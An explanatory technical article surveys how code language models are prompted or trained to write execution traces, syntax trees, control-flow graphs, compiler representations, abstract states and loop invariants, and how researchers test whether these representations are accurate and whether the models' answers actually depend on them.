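# Getting code language models to write symbolic representations of programs, and testing whether they are faithful

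## Symbolic forms of a program and two meanings of faithful

A code language model, or code model, is a language model that people use to read, write or reason about computer programs. When asked about a program, it can answer directly or write a description of the program first. The description can be ordinary prose or a representation, which is a description in a notation with fixed rules, such as a list of the values each variable takes or a formula that holds whenever the program reaches a certain line. Researchers use "faithful" to mean either that the representation describes the program correctly or that the model's answer actually comes from the representation, and a representation can be faithful in one sense but not the other.

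Sullivan and Elsayed (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Act as Symbolic Reasoners?*, reviewed 14 papers on symbolic reasoning in language models and could not answer the question in their title. Eight of the 14 papers attached an external symbolic module to the language model, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning the language model did. They listed several open problems, including how far a model such as Code Llama, Meta's model for programming, could generate a symbolic representation of a program.

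A formal description is useful mainly because a machine can check it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a function that merges overlapping intervals. The function should sort them by start point, but a bug makes it sort by end point, which puts [10, 20] before [1, 100]. A model might describe this step as "the intervals should be sorted before merging", and a reader would probably accept this because the intervals are sorted, although by the wrong end. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program when a condition is false. One that compares each start point with the next would expose the bug by failing on this input.

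The idea is nearly as old as programming. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) begins its history of the field with a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. Someone who has only the numbers and the final sum must check the whole addition at once, because of the carries. If the author also writes down the total of each column, the checker can take the columns one at a time.

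*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that reasoning in natural language can be misleading, but also that formal reasoning is difficult to apply to open-ended tasks like question answering. Programs suit formal notation better, because a program already has an exact meaning for the description to match.

### One program in seven forms

The following Python function adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

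```
def total(n):
    i = 0
    s = 0
    while n > i:
        i = i + 1
        s = s + i
    return s
```

We can ask what total(4) returns and whether the function can ever return a negative number. The answers are 10 and no. One run is enough to answer the first question, but the second covers every run, including total(-7), where the loop never starts and the function returns 0.

Three common representations describe how the program is put together. A syntax tree shows how its statements and expressions nest:

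```
(function total (n)
  (assign i 0)
  (assign s 0)
  (while (> n i)
    (assign i (+ i 1))
    (assign s (+ s i)))
  (return s))
```

A control-flow graph shows which piece of code can run after which. It descends from the flowchart, which Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, defined loosely as a directed graph with a command at each vertex and an edge for each possible passage of control:

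```
A: i = 0; s = 0           then B
B: n > i ?                then C if true, D if false
C: i = i + 1; s = s + i   then B
D: return s
```

A compiler intermediate representation is a simple language that a compiler uses between source code and machine code. In a common style each name gets its value at only one place, and a "phi" instruction picks between values according to where control came from:

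```
entry: jump head
head:  i1 = phi(0 from entry, i2 from body)
       s1 = phi(0 from entry, s2 from body)
       if n > i1 jump body else jump exit
body:  i2 = i1 + 1
       s2 = s1 + i2
       jump head
exit:  return s1
```

The other forms describe what the program does when it runs. An execution trace is the list of variable values after each step of one run. If we record (i, s) each time total(4) reaches the loop test, the trace is (0,0), (1,1), (2,3), (3,6), (4,10).

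An abstract state covers all the values that the variables can have at one program point, for instance by giving an interval for each variable. At the return statement, the abstract state includes the interval [0, ∞) for s.

A loop invariant is a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. The equation 2s = i(i+1) is an invariant of this loop, and every pair in the trace satisfies it.

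A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. It usually consists of preconditions, which must hold when the program starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. One postcondition for this function is that if n ≥ 0, then twice the result equals n(n+1).

| Form | What does total(4) return? | Can the result be negative? | What can check the form |
|---|---|---|---|
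| Syntax tree | Only after someone runs it | Only after further analysis | A parser |
| Control-flow graph | Only after someone runs it | Only after further analysis | A compiler's own graph, for comparison |
| Intermediate representation | Only after someone runs it | Only after further analysis | A compiler, or running both versions on the same inputs |
| Execution trace | 10, from the last pair | No answer: it covers one run | An interpreter that logs the variables |
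| Abstract state | No answer: any value from 0 up fits | Never | A static analyser or a verifier |
| Loop invariant | 10, given that i is 4 at the end | Never | A verifier with a solver |
| Postcondition | 10, since 2 × 10 = 4 × 5 | Not for n ≥ 0; open for n < 0 | A verifier with a solver; tests, for single inputs |

The invariant rules out a negative result even without the interval, because i and i+1 are consecutive integers and their product is never negative. The postcondition doesn't cover negative inputs, although it looks like the most complete of the seven descriptions. Ruling out a negative result for every n also requires stating that the function returns 0 for negative inputs. Which form to ask a model for therefore depends on the question, and a longer or more mathematical description won't necessarily answer it.

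### How a machine checks a formula about a loop

A trace is easy to check by running the program and comparing, but a formula about all runs needs different tools. A verifier is a program that checks whether code meets a specification. It turns the code and the statements attached to it into logical formulas, all of which must be true if the code is correct. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, or shows that there are none. The verifier typically gives the solver the negation of each formula, so any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if it shows that there are none, the original formula is proved.

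Floyd attached a proposition to every edge of a flowchart and required that, for each command, if the proposition on the edge entering it is true, the proposition on the edge leaving it is also true. He foresaw a "verifying program" for which the programmer would mark only the entrances and one edge in each innermost loop. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts. His notation P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when it completes. Invariants matter because of his rule for loops. If one pass through the body leaves P true whenever P and the loop condition B both hold, then a loop that starts with P true finishes with P true and B false.

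For total, let P be 2s = i(i+1). Before the loop, both sides are 0. One pass replaces i by i+1 and s by s+i+1, so twice the new s is i(i+1) + 2(i+1) = (i+1)(i+2), which is the same formula with the new i. After the loop, 2s = i(i+1) and n ≤ i, but the postcondition has n in place of i. The proof therefore needs a second invariant, i ≤ n. It holds at the start if n ≥ 0, and each pass preserves it because the body runs only when n > i. Together with n ≤ i, it implies i = n. Floyd's first example, also a summation loop, includes a bound on i for the same purpose. If a model writes only the equation, the invariant is true, but a verifier cannot prove the postcondition from it.

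Hoare's triples describe a program's result only if the program terminates, and this limitation carries over to any pipeline built on these tools. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. If y is 0, it loops forever, yet the statement proved about it remains true. Termination needs a separate argument, and Floyd's method is to find a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall indefinitely. In `total`, n − i falls by one on each pass, and the loop stops when n − i reaches zero.

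Hoare's other reservation is about arithmetic. When a number grows too large for the machine, the program may halt, or the value may stay at the maximum or wrap round. Python's integers have no such limit, so the answer above is still "no". With signed 32-bit integers that wrap round, however, total(65536) is −2,147,450,880. Anyone asking a model whether a result can be negative must therefore specify the arithmetic first, because otherwise both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

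We can use Hoare's rule to check an invariant, but not to find one. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general method for computing invariants. It runs a program on descriptions of values, such as intervals, instead of the values themselves.

### The scratchpad

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) brought the execution trace to language models in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to write intermediate steps into a buffer called a scratchpad before giving the answer. For long addition, the scratchpad held the digits and carries. For programs, it held a trace in which each executed source line is followed by the resulting values of the local variables.

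They tested a model of about 137 billion parameters on 200 small synthetic Python programs with loops and conditionals, much like total. With a few examples in the prompt, the model predicted the output correctly for 11% of programs when it answered directly and for 26.5% when it wrote the trace first. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 20% and 41.5%. The 26.5% figure used a relaxed scoring rule, because the model kept writing the function's variable name on the last line where the format required "output". Under the original rule, it scored roughly zero. But on human-written programs, with only 374 training tasks, direct answers did better than tracing (10% against 5%), and tracing improved only with more training data.

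Those models are long out of date, but the format has lasted, and so has Nye and colleagues' explanation for the gains. They proposed that a model that writes down its steps can use more computation on longer problems, and can refer back to stored values instead of carrying everything in its internal activations. This explanation assumes that the model does refer back to those values, but for years few people examined the written steps. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that earlier studies of code execution had mostly scored the models' outputs rather than their traces.

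### Accuracy and strength

A representation is accurate if it is correct about what the program does. A trace is accurate if it matches the interpreter line by line. An abstract state is accurate if it includes every possible value, which program analysts call soundness. Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, illustrate this with a loop that always ends with a variable at 6. The interval [8, 10] is wrong because it excludes 6. Both [4, 10] and [6, 6] are right, and [6, 6] is also tight enough to prove that the program never reaches its error state.

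The two true descriptions differ in strength, which is how much wrong behaviour a stated property rules out. A property that is true of every program, such as s = s, has no strength. One way to measure strength is to check the property against mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate bug. If `s = s + i` in total becomes `s = s - i`, the claim that s is never negative fails. If the two lines in the loop body are swapped instead, total(4) returns 6. The claim about the sign still holds, but 2s = i(i+1) fails. If the loop test becomes `n >= i`, total(4) returns 15, and only the postcondition fails.

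Models can do much better at writing assertions that run than at either kind of faithfulness. Le-Anh and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, to insert assertions into correct programs. It scored 0.90 for assertions that run, 0.63 for assertions that hold on correct executions, and 0.26 for rejecting mutants. One kind of failure they describe is an assertion that is true of every list, such as `assert len(intervals) >= 0`.

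### Dependence

Both properties concern the representation and the program, so they can be measured without looking at the model's answer. Dependence holds when the representation determines the model's answer, so that changing the representation changes the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement between the representation and the answer does not establish dependence. A model may write a perfect trace ending in (4,10) but answer 10 because it recognised the sum of the first four integers. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, in which one edits the trace, leaves the program unchanged, and checks whether the answer follows the edited trace.

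| | The answer depends on the representation | The answer does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The trace ends in (4,10) and the model answers 10. After an edit to (4,11) it answers 11. | The trace ends in (4,10) and the model answers 10. After an edit to (4,11) it still answers 10. |
| Not accurate | A slip gives (3,7), (4,11), and the model answers 11. | The same slip, and the model answers 10. |

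Before the edit, the two cells in the upper row are identical. No amount of checking the trace against the program will separate them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a well-known earlier version of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separated plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning. They argued that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also ruled out tests of faithfulness that rely on human-provided correct answers, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. An interpreter's trace does not come from a human, but it also serves as a correct answer, so comparing a model's trace with it is an excellent way to test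 accuracy but does not test faithfulness in their sense. Formal notation may add to the confusion if readers mistake a trace that passes every check for a record of the model's reasoning.

Dependence is narrower than what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness. A model that copies its answer from the last pair of a trace depends on that pair, but may have ignored the rest. Dependence can be tested, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no, and measurements of dependence fit that because they are percentages.

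Somov and colleagues had models trace short Python functions and then predict the output. The largest model, Qwen3-235B with its reasoning mode off, gave an answer that matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but its answers matched both the original trace and an edited one in only 16%. Part of the gap may be because the model found it hard to work out what the edited run would return. Even so, the 74% agreement alone would have looked like good evidence that the model relied on its trace.

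The best evidence of inaccurate traces comes from arithmetic, where traces are easier to check than in prose. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems with every quantity and dependency recorded, so a program can check each step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and their only errors were in which quantities a step used, which human readers easily miss. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also reports frequent invalid traces before correct solutions, and finds that reinforcement learning can raise solution accuracy while trace validity falls.

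Two further experiments by Puduppully and colleagues suggest that not all such cases belong under "not accurate, not used". Models trained on traces from unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace but still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, mostly the short ones. Those answers cannot have come from what the traces stated. On the longest problems, these models scored 17%, about what a model would score by always answering zero. Models trained on lightly shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace either, yet they scored 60% on the same problems, slightly above the 58% of models trained on clean traces. The most likely explanation is that the shuffled traces still carried information that the models used, in a form that the checker rejects. Puduppully and colleagues note that they did not measure whether a trace is a faithful record of the computation.

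A pipeline can also ensure dependence by design if a separate tool, rather than the model, produces the answer. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) examines neurosymbolic systems in which the model translates a problem into a formal language and a symbolic reasoner solves the translation. For total, the model would write the function as formulas, and a solver would decide whether any n makes the result negative. The answer then depends on the representation, regardless of what the model might have guessed. A mistranslation still produces a wrong answer, so correctness depends on how accurately the model translates, which the choice of formal language affects.

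## Asking for execution traces and program structure

The simplest way to get a representation from a model is to describe the format in the prompt and show an example. To trace `total`, the prompt might read:

```
Trace the call total(4). Each time the loop test runs, write (i,s).
Then write "result:" and the value returned. Write nothing else.
For total(2), the right output is:
(0,0), (1,1), (2,3)
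result: 3
```

A prompt like this doesn't guarantee the right format, but current models usually comply, and a parser can catch the exceptions. *MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026) required every answer to be a single JSON object with fixed fields. Its parser cleaned up stray formatting and checked the fields, and most models got one retry after a failure. Two of the 1,768 responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, failed the format check.

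Grammar-restricted decoding is stricter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, which is the program that picks the next token, can discard all the tokens that would break a given grammar and pick from the rest. A grammar for the trace above could be:

```
output = pair { ", " pair } newline "result: " number
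pair   = "(" number "," number ")"
number = [ "-" ] digit { digit }
```

The grammar guarantees only that every finished output has the right form. It allows (0,0), (1,1), (2,3), (3,7), (4,11) with the result 11, but also the single pair (9,9) with the result 2. An output can still be cut off at the length limit. Unless the grammar includes a way to write "cannot tell", the model has to produce a trace even for a program it cannot follow.

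Some notations also have rules that an ordinary grammar cannot express, such as the rule in many compiler representations that each name gets its value in only one place. Compiling the output is therefore a stricter test of form, but a program that compiles can still be completely wrong. In *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate GCC's intermediate representation into that of LLVM, the other major open-source compiler. They compiled the translations of 1,192 solutions to competitive programming problems and ran them on the original tests. LLM Compiler, which Meta trained on LLVM's representation and assembly code, wrote translations that compiled in 80.9% of cases but passed the tests in 0.45%.

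Fine-tuning on examples made by a tool can improve both form and accuracy. Such examples are easy to make, because compiling one C file with both compilers gives a matching pair. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues made about 323,000 pairs and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on them. On competition programs, the share of its translations that passed the tests rose from 0.02% to 63.3%, compared with 19.3% for gpt-oss-120b, the best general model they tried. On a second set of much shorter functions, the gap was smaller, with the fine-tuned model at 79.1% and gpt-oss-120b at 72.8%. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that any single output is correct, though, and about 10% of the fine-tuned model's translations of the competition programs compiled but failed the tests.

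The choice of notation also matters a little. In *GramTrans*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths word problems by writing short programs. They used four notations that differed in how hard they are to parse. In the easiest, the next symbol always determines which grammar rule applies, partly because operators come before their operands, as in the syntax tree of `total`. The model solved 82.0% of the problems in this notation and 80.4% in the hardest.

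A two-stage pipeline uses two model calls. The first writes the representation, and the second is given the first call's output and answers the question. If the second call isn't given the program, all its information about the program must come from the representation, though a model that recognises the sum from the pairs can still answer 10 despite a mistake in them. If the second call is also given the program, it can ignore the representation. Separate calls can also hide other information. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) used separate calls to write a program, simulate it on test inputs and fix it, so the simulation call never received the expected output and could not copy it.

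### Training models to write traces

The trace in the prompt above records two variables at one point in the loop. Fuller formats, like the scratchpad, record every executed line with all the local variables. Here is total(1), with two dots for a value that has not changed:

```
def total(n):    {"n": 1}
i = 0            {"n": .., "i": 0}
s = 0            {"n": .., "i": .., "s": 0}
while n > i:     {"n": .., "i": .., "s": ..}
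i = i + 1        {"n": .., "i": 1, "s": ..}
s = s + i        {"n": .., "i": .., "s": 1}
while n > i:     {"n": .., "i": .., "s": ..}
return s         returns 1
```

*CRUXEval* is the most common test of how well models follow a program's execution. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had Code Llama generate 102,000 short Python functions with inputs, and ran them to get the outputs. They removed functions with heavy arithmetic and any others a good programmer could not work out in a minute or so, then picked 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. In the output task, the model fills in the right-hand side of an assertion such as `assert f("xxxxaaee") == ??` and passes if the assertion holds. (A second task asks for any input that produces a given output.) The function in this example strips any a's from the end of the string and then any e's. Since the string ends in e, the first step removes nothing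 and the result is "xxxxaa", but GPT-4 answered "xxxx". Overall, GPT-4 got 63% of outputs right when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step.

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on execution traces in the format above, at a much larger scale than anyone had before. The team collected more than 120 million Python functions, generated inputs for them with a language model and random testing, and recorded the local variables at each step. They also added traces of competition solutions and of the unit tests in more than 21,000 builds of real software projects.

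To measure what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters with and without them. Adding the traces raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score for fixing real bugs in software projects barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. Learning to trace seems to have made the model better at tracing, which may not make it a better programming assistant.

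Before reinforcement learning, the full-size model answered 87.3% of CRUXEval correctly when it wrote a trace and 83.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy with ordinary language to 94.3% but barely changed its accuracy with traces, which rose to 87.7%. Traces were less than half as long, averaging 497 tokens against 1,164, and a program can check them line by line.

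*CWM* includes such a check on CRUXEval. 99.6% of the model's traces had valid form, and on average 96.9% of the states in a trace matched the interpreter's exactly, but only 88.0% of the final outputs were right. A few wrong states per hundred can make many final outputs wrong, because later states build on earlier ones.

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found three main reasons why Code World Model's traces go wrong. One is length. A trace of total(n) in the format above has 3n + 5 lines. Lines average about 23 tokens on CRUXEval, and at that rate a trace of total(1000) would need nearly 70,000 tokens. Rahmani's limit of 8,000 tokens would cut the trace off soon after n passes 110. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, traces that hit the limit were almost as common as wrong answers (4.1% and 4.5%).

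Models make more mistakes with text strings than with numbers. Strings made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the failures. When Rahmani nested five operations, the model was right every time for numbers, lists and other non-string types, though with only ten programs per type. With strings it was right 25% of the time. This is probably because the model receives text as tokens rather than characters, and the same characters can be split into different tokens depending on what surrounds them. For example, a model may have to find "-." in "a-.-.b", whose tokens don't include the one for "-." on its own.

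The third cause is choosing the wrong next line. Rahmani tested this with programs that only shuffle the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, but when Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, so that the model only had to update the state, accuracy was still 90% after 128. The model could update the variables well enough but lost track of which line came next. Including each executed line in the trace is therefore worth the extra tokens, because a checker can then find the step where the model chose the wrong line.

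Splitting nested expressions into separate assignments may also help, since each intermediate value then appears in the trace. In Rahmani's experiment, the model's accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4% after this rewriting. But Rahmani rewrote only the programs the model had failed on, so the score could not have fallen, and rewriting every program might produce a smaller gain.

Other recent work shortens the trace. Maimon and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 80 million traces as ordinary explanations, which can skip the dull parts of a loop. Fine-tuning on these explanations raised Qwen2.5-7B's CRUXEval score from 48.5% to 75.5%. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for the right output. Their method gives up the line-by-line check. They discarded any explanation whose final output was wrong, but one with a mistake in the middle and the right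 final output would have stayed in the training data. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models on debugger sessions, so that a model can jump straight to a breakpoint or a return statement. A small model trained only on such data correctly predicted 57.7% of CRUXEval outputs using a breakpoint command. Skipping steps saves tokens, but accuracy fell as the jumps got longer.

### Output prediction in 2026

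CRUXEval's functions are too short to show much about current models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard competition problems. Each case has four tasks. The model predicts the program's final output for two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run. For the longer run, it also predicts the values of chosen variables at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. In one case, the short run makes five passes through the loop and the longer run makes 1,002. The models could not run code or use other tools.

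| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| qwen3.8-27b, reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

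Reasoning makes more difference than the choice of model. Nye and colleagues found a similar gain with their scratchpad in 2021, although the reasoning models choose for themselves what to write before they answer. They still make many errors on longer runs. When the same Python program was given an input that made it run longer, the reasoning models went from right to wrong 339 times and from wrong to right 26 times. Longer runs also tend to involve larger numbers and different branches, so length may not be the whole explanation.

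The last two columns matter most for anyone who wants a trace. Every reasoning model predicted the variables after the loop less accurately than the final output of the same run, although a program usually computes its output from those variables. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had to get several variables right at once. Still, a correct output is weak evidence that the model got the program's state right.

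Contest programs may also be easier than library code. The benchmark includes 30 inputs to one long routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The best model answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and the other six settings answered none.

### Asking for program structure

*Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, on program structure. The researchers compiled 164 C++ programs from HumanEval into LLVM's intermediate representation and gave the models four tasks.

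In the most direct test of structure, models had to reconstruct each program's control-flow graph. GPT-4 found the right blocks of code in 50 of the 164 programs and drew the whole graph correctly in 39. No other model got more than 16 right, and Code Llama got none. Loops and branches caused many of the errors. In our graph of `total`, for example, a model might list A, B, C and D correctly but leave out the edge from C back to B, which would turn the loop into an if statement.

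The models did even worse at turning the representation back into source code (decompilation). At each of the compiler's four optimisation levels, at most 15 of GPT-4's programs passed all their tests. The models often skipped instructions, including whole if statements inside loops, and filled the gaps with something plausible.

The summarisation results are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues measured how closely each summary's wording matched a reference, which is a poor guide to whether the summary is true. LLaMA 3.1 had the highest average scores but summarised only 81 of the 164 programs, while GPT-4 summarised all of them.

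For execution reasoning, the models had to decide which assertions about a program hold. GPT-4 got every assertion right for 36% of programs when it read the compiler's representation and for 72% when it read the C++ source. Code Llama's scores were 27% and 80%. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because HumanEval's assertions are tests that a correct program passes, so a model can score well by assuming the program does what its name suggests. Jiang and colleagues found 35 programs for which GPT-4 had guessed in roughly this way, using function names or the pattern of the expected results. The drop from source code to compiler representation is more informative than either score. Models can give worse answers when they reason over a lower-level form, even though that form makes every step of the program explicit.

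Newer models are much better, but they still have trouble with details. Maganti and colleagues converted small machine-learning programs into MLIR, a family of compiler representations, and had a language model alter them. They ran each original and altered version on the same input and labelled the pair as equivalent, different or failing. Nine models predicted both outputs and then chose a label. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 92.65% of the labels right, but always answering "equivalent" would have been right about 65% of the time. Gemini correctly labelled only 69% of the pairs whose outputs differed, which are the ones that matter when checking that a compiler hasn't broken a program. A judge model gave its predicted outputs 5.04 out of 10. Gemini could often tell that two programs differed without working out what either computed.

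Running the output does not always show whether its structure is correct. *ATLAS* (2026) studies the recovery of LLVM's representation from machine code, and finds that recovered code can compile and run even though its control flow looks quite different from the original. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to run the code, but the result is inaccurate for someone who wants to analyse its structure, even if it passes every test. Checking the structure requires comparing the control-flow graph with a reference.

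### Writing something else before a translation

Earlier work gave some reason to think that a syntax tree or a summary might help a model translate code between programming languages. Szafraniec and colleagues used compiler representations to train better translation models, and Huang and colleagues reported an average gain of 12.7 points from syntax trees.

In *NL in the Middle*, Tai, Nie and colleagues (2025) used prompts to get models to write symbolic representations of programs. They took 1,000 programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Python and translated each into the other four languages. A translation counted as successful if it compiled, ran and passed the tests. Their main model was Open GPT4 8X7B, which is an open model and not a version of GPT-4.

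| What the model did | Successful translations |
|---|---|
| Translated directly, no example | 28.6% |
| Translated directly, one example | 33.5% |
| Wrote a summary, then translated, in one call | 42.4% |
| Wrote a syntax tree, then translated, in one call | 32.2% |
| Wrote a summary; a second call translated the summary | 10.7% |
| Wrote a syntax tree; a second call translated the tree | 2.6% |

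Tai and colleagues compare the summary's 42.4% with the 28.6% for direct translation. But the prompts that asked for a summary or a tree in one call also contained a worked example, so 33.5% is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the summary improves the result by about nine percentage points, and the syntax tree lowers it slightly.

The two-stage results show that performance drops when the answer has to depend on the representation. Some loss is unavoidable with a summary, because it leaves out details and the second call can't see the program. But syntax trees did worse than summaries, even though a complete tree contains everything a translator needs. The model must have written the trees badly or read them badly, and using a parser to produce them would have removed the writing errors.

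The benefit of a summary also depends on the model. StarCoder gained less than two points, and CodeGen fell from 18.4% to 4.9%. All three models are weak by current standards. In an earlier study by other researchers, GPT-4 scored 82.0% on the same programs with no intermediate step, which leaves much less room for a summary to help.

Writing the solution in another programming language first is no more reliable. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Code Generation with Intermediate Languages*, tested eleven models on writing programs from a description, with an intermediate solution in another programming language, in pseudo-code or in plain language. Plain language worked best on average for the larger models, and no programming language helped across the board. GPT-4's score for Go programs fell by 18.3 points when it wrote Python first. Whether the intermediate solution was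 correct also had little to do with whether the final program was. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra writing helps whatever it contains, in which case a gain in accuracy is no sign that the model used what it wrote. (Dafny, which comes with a verifier, is a different kind of intermediate language, and a later section deals with it.)

### When a tool should write the representation

If the code runs, an interpreter should write the trace. Python has a built-in hook for following a program line by line, and logging total(1000) takes a fraction of a second. The best result in the 2026 benchmark for variables in the middle of a long run was 65.5%, whereas an interpreter scores 100% by definition. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which models work through code, describes a similar division of labour, in which the model proposes a procedure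 and an interpreter or solver carries it out. The model can still choose which inputs to try and which variables to log, and explain what the trace means for the question. A separate test is still needed to check whether the model uses the trace.

Tools are an even better choice for program structure than for traces, because a parser doesn't need to run the program. Python can print the syntax tree of `total` in one line of code, and a compiler can print the control-flow graph of a C++ program. A model is worth considering when no suitable tool exists. For example, Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues trained a model to translate GCC's representation into LLVM's because the plug-in that once did this has not kept up with either compiler since 2013. A model is also worth considering for fragments that don't parse and programs that can't compile because files are missing.

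Traces are harder to get than parse trees, because plenty of code parses but can't easily be run. It may need packages that no longer install or a service that the developer can't reach, it may be unsafe to run outside a sandbox, or it may take hours to run. Maimon and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions could replace real execution. Their models wrote several solutions to a competition problem, predicted what each would print on the public tests, and submitted the one with the most predicted passes. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points, and real execution did only slightly better.

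That is encouraging, but every program in the experiment could be run, because scoring the predictions required it. Code that can't be run often depends on libraries or services whose behaviour isn't in the prompt, so a model tracing it has to guess what they return. Such a trace is best treated as a hypothesis. One way to test part of it is to replace the missing pieces with simple stand-ins and run the rest.

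An execution trace can't always show whether a program terminates, because a program still running after five seconds may be stuck in an infinite loop or just slow. The Code World Model paper tests whether models can predict termination for 230 small Python programs, half of which terminate. Its model, which was trained on execution traces, was right 94% of the time with reasoning but only 37% without it, below the 50% it would have scored by always answering "yes". Qwen3-32B, which did not have that training, also reached 94% with reasoning, so training on traces probably doesn't explain the high score.

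## Asking for abstract states and loop invariants

A trace describes one run, but `total` has a different run for every n. Abstract states and loop invariants describe all the runs. A tool can compute abstract states by following fixed rules, whereas an invariant often starts as a guess that a verifier then checks. So far, language models have been more useful for guessing invariants than for computing abstract states.

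### Interval analysis by hand

Interval analysis runs a program on ranges of values. For `total`, n can be in (−∞, ∞), and after the first two assignments i and s are both in [0, 0]. The rest of the analysis needs four operations.

A transfer function applies a statement to intervals. Adding [a, b] to [c, d] gives [a+c, b+d], so `i = i + 1` turns [0, 1] into [1, 2]. A filter keeps only the values that can pass a test. The loop body runs only when n > i, and i is at least 0, so n is at least 1 inside the loop. A join merges two states that meet at the same point into the smallest intervals that cover both. The loop test is such a point, because the program reaches it from the start of the function and again from the end of the body. We can write all this as five equations:

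```
start = { i: [0,0], s: [0,0] }
test  = join(start, after)
body  = filter(n > i, test)
after = transfer(i = i + 1, then s = s + i, body)
exit  = filter(n <= i, test)
```

The state at `test` depends on the state at `after`, which depends on the state at `test`. To solve the equations, we begin with the values at `start` and go round repeatedly:

| Passes through the body | i at the loop test | s at the loop test |
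|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| up to 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| up to 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |
| up to 3 | [0, 3] | [0, 6] |

The upper bounds keep rising because n has no limit, so the analysis would never finish. The fourth operation, widening, makes it stop by setting to infinity any bound that has moved outwards since the previous pass. After the first pass, both upper bounds have gone from 0 to 1 and both lower bounds are still 0, so i and s both become [0, ∞). Another pass gives [1, ∞) for both at the end of the body, and joining that with the starting values gives [0, ∞) again. The intervals have stopped changing, so they cover every run. At the return statement s is in [0, ∞), so the function never returns a negative number.

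Widening can lose precision. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a loop that starts with a = 0 and adds 1 while a < 6. Joins alone produce [0, 6], while widening produces [0, ∞), which is sound but weaker. Many analysers follow widening with narrowing, a step that recovers some of the precision.

Intervals also treat each variable separately. Our result allows i = 4 with s = 0, which no run produces, so we cannot use it to prove that twice the result is n(n+1). The transfer functions must also match the machine's arithmetic. With 32-bit integers that wrap around, `s + i` can overflow, and total(65536) returns a negative number, so the analysis would have to let s take any value.

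### Models as abstract interpreters

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether models from early 2025 or earlier could carry out this analysis themselves. They presented the study at a workshop that October under a new title, *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters*. They took 22 C programs from SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools, rewrote them in a simpler language and labelled every program point. The model had to give an interval for each variable at each point. A verifier called UAutomizer then checked whether each of these abstract states was sound.

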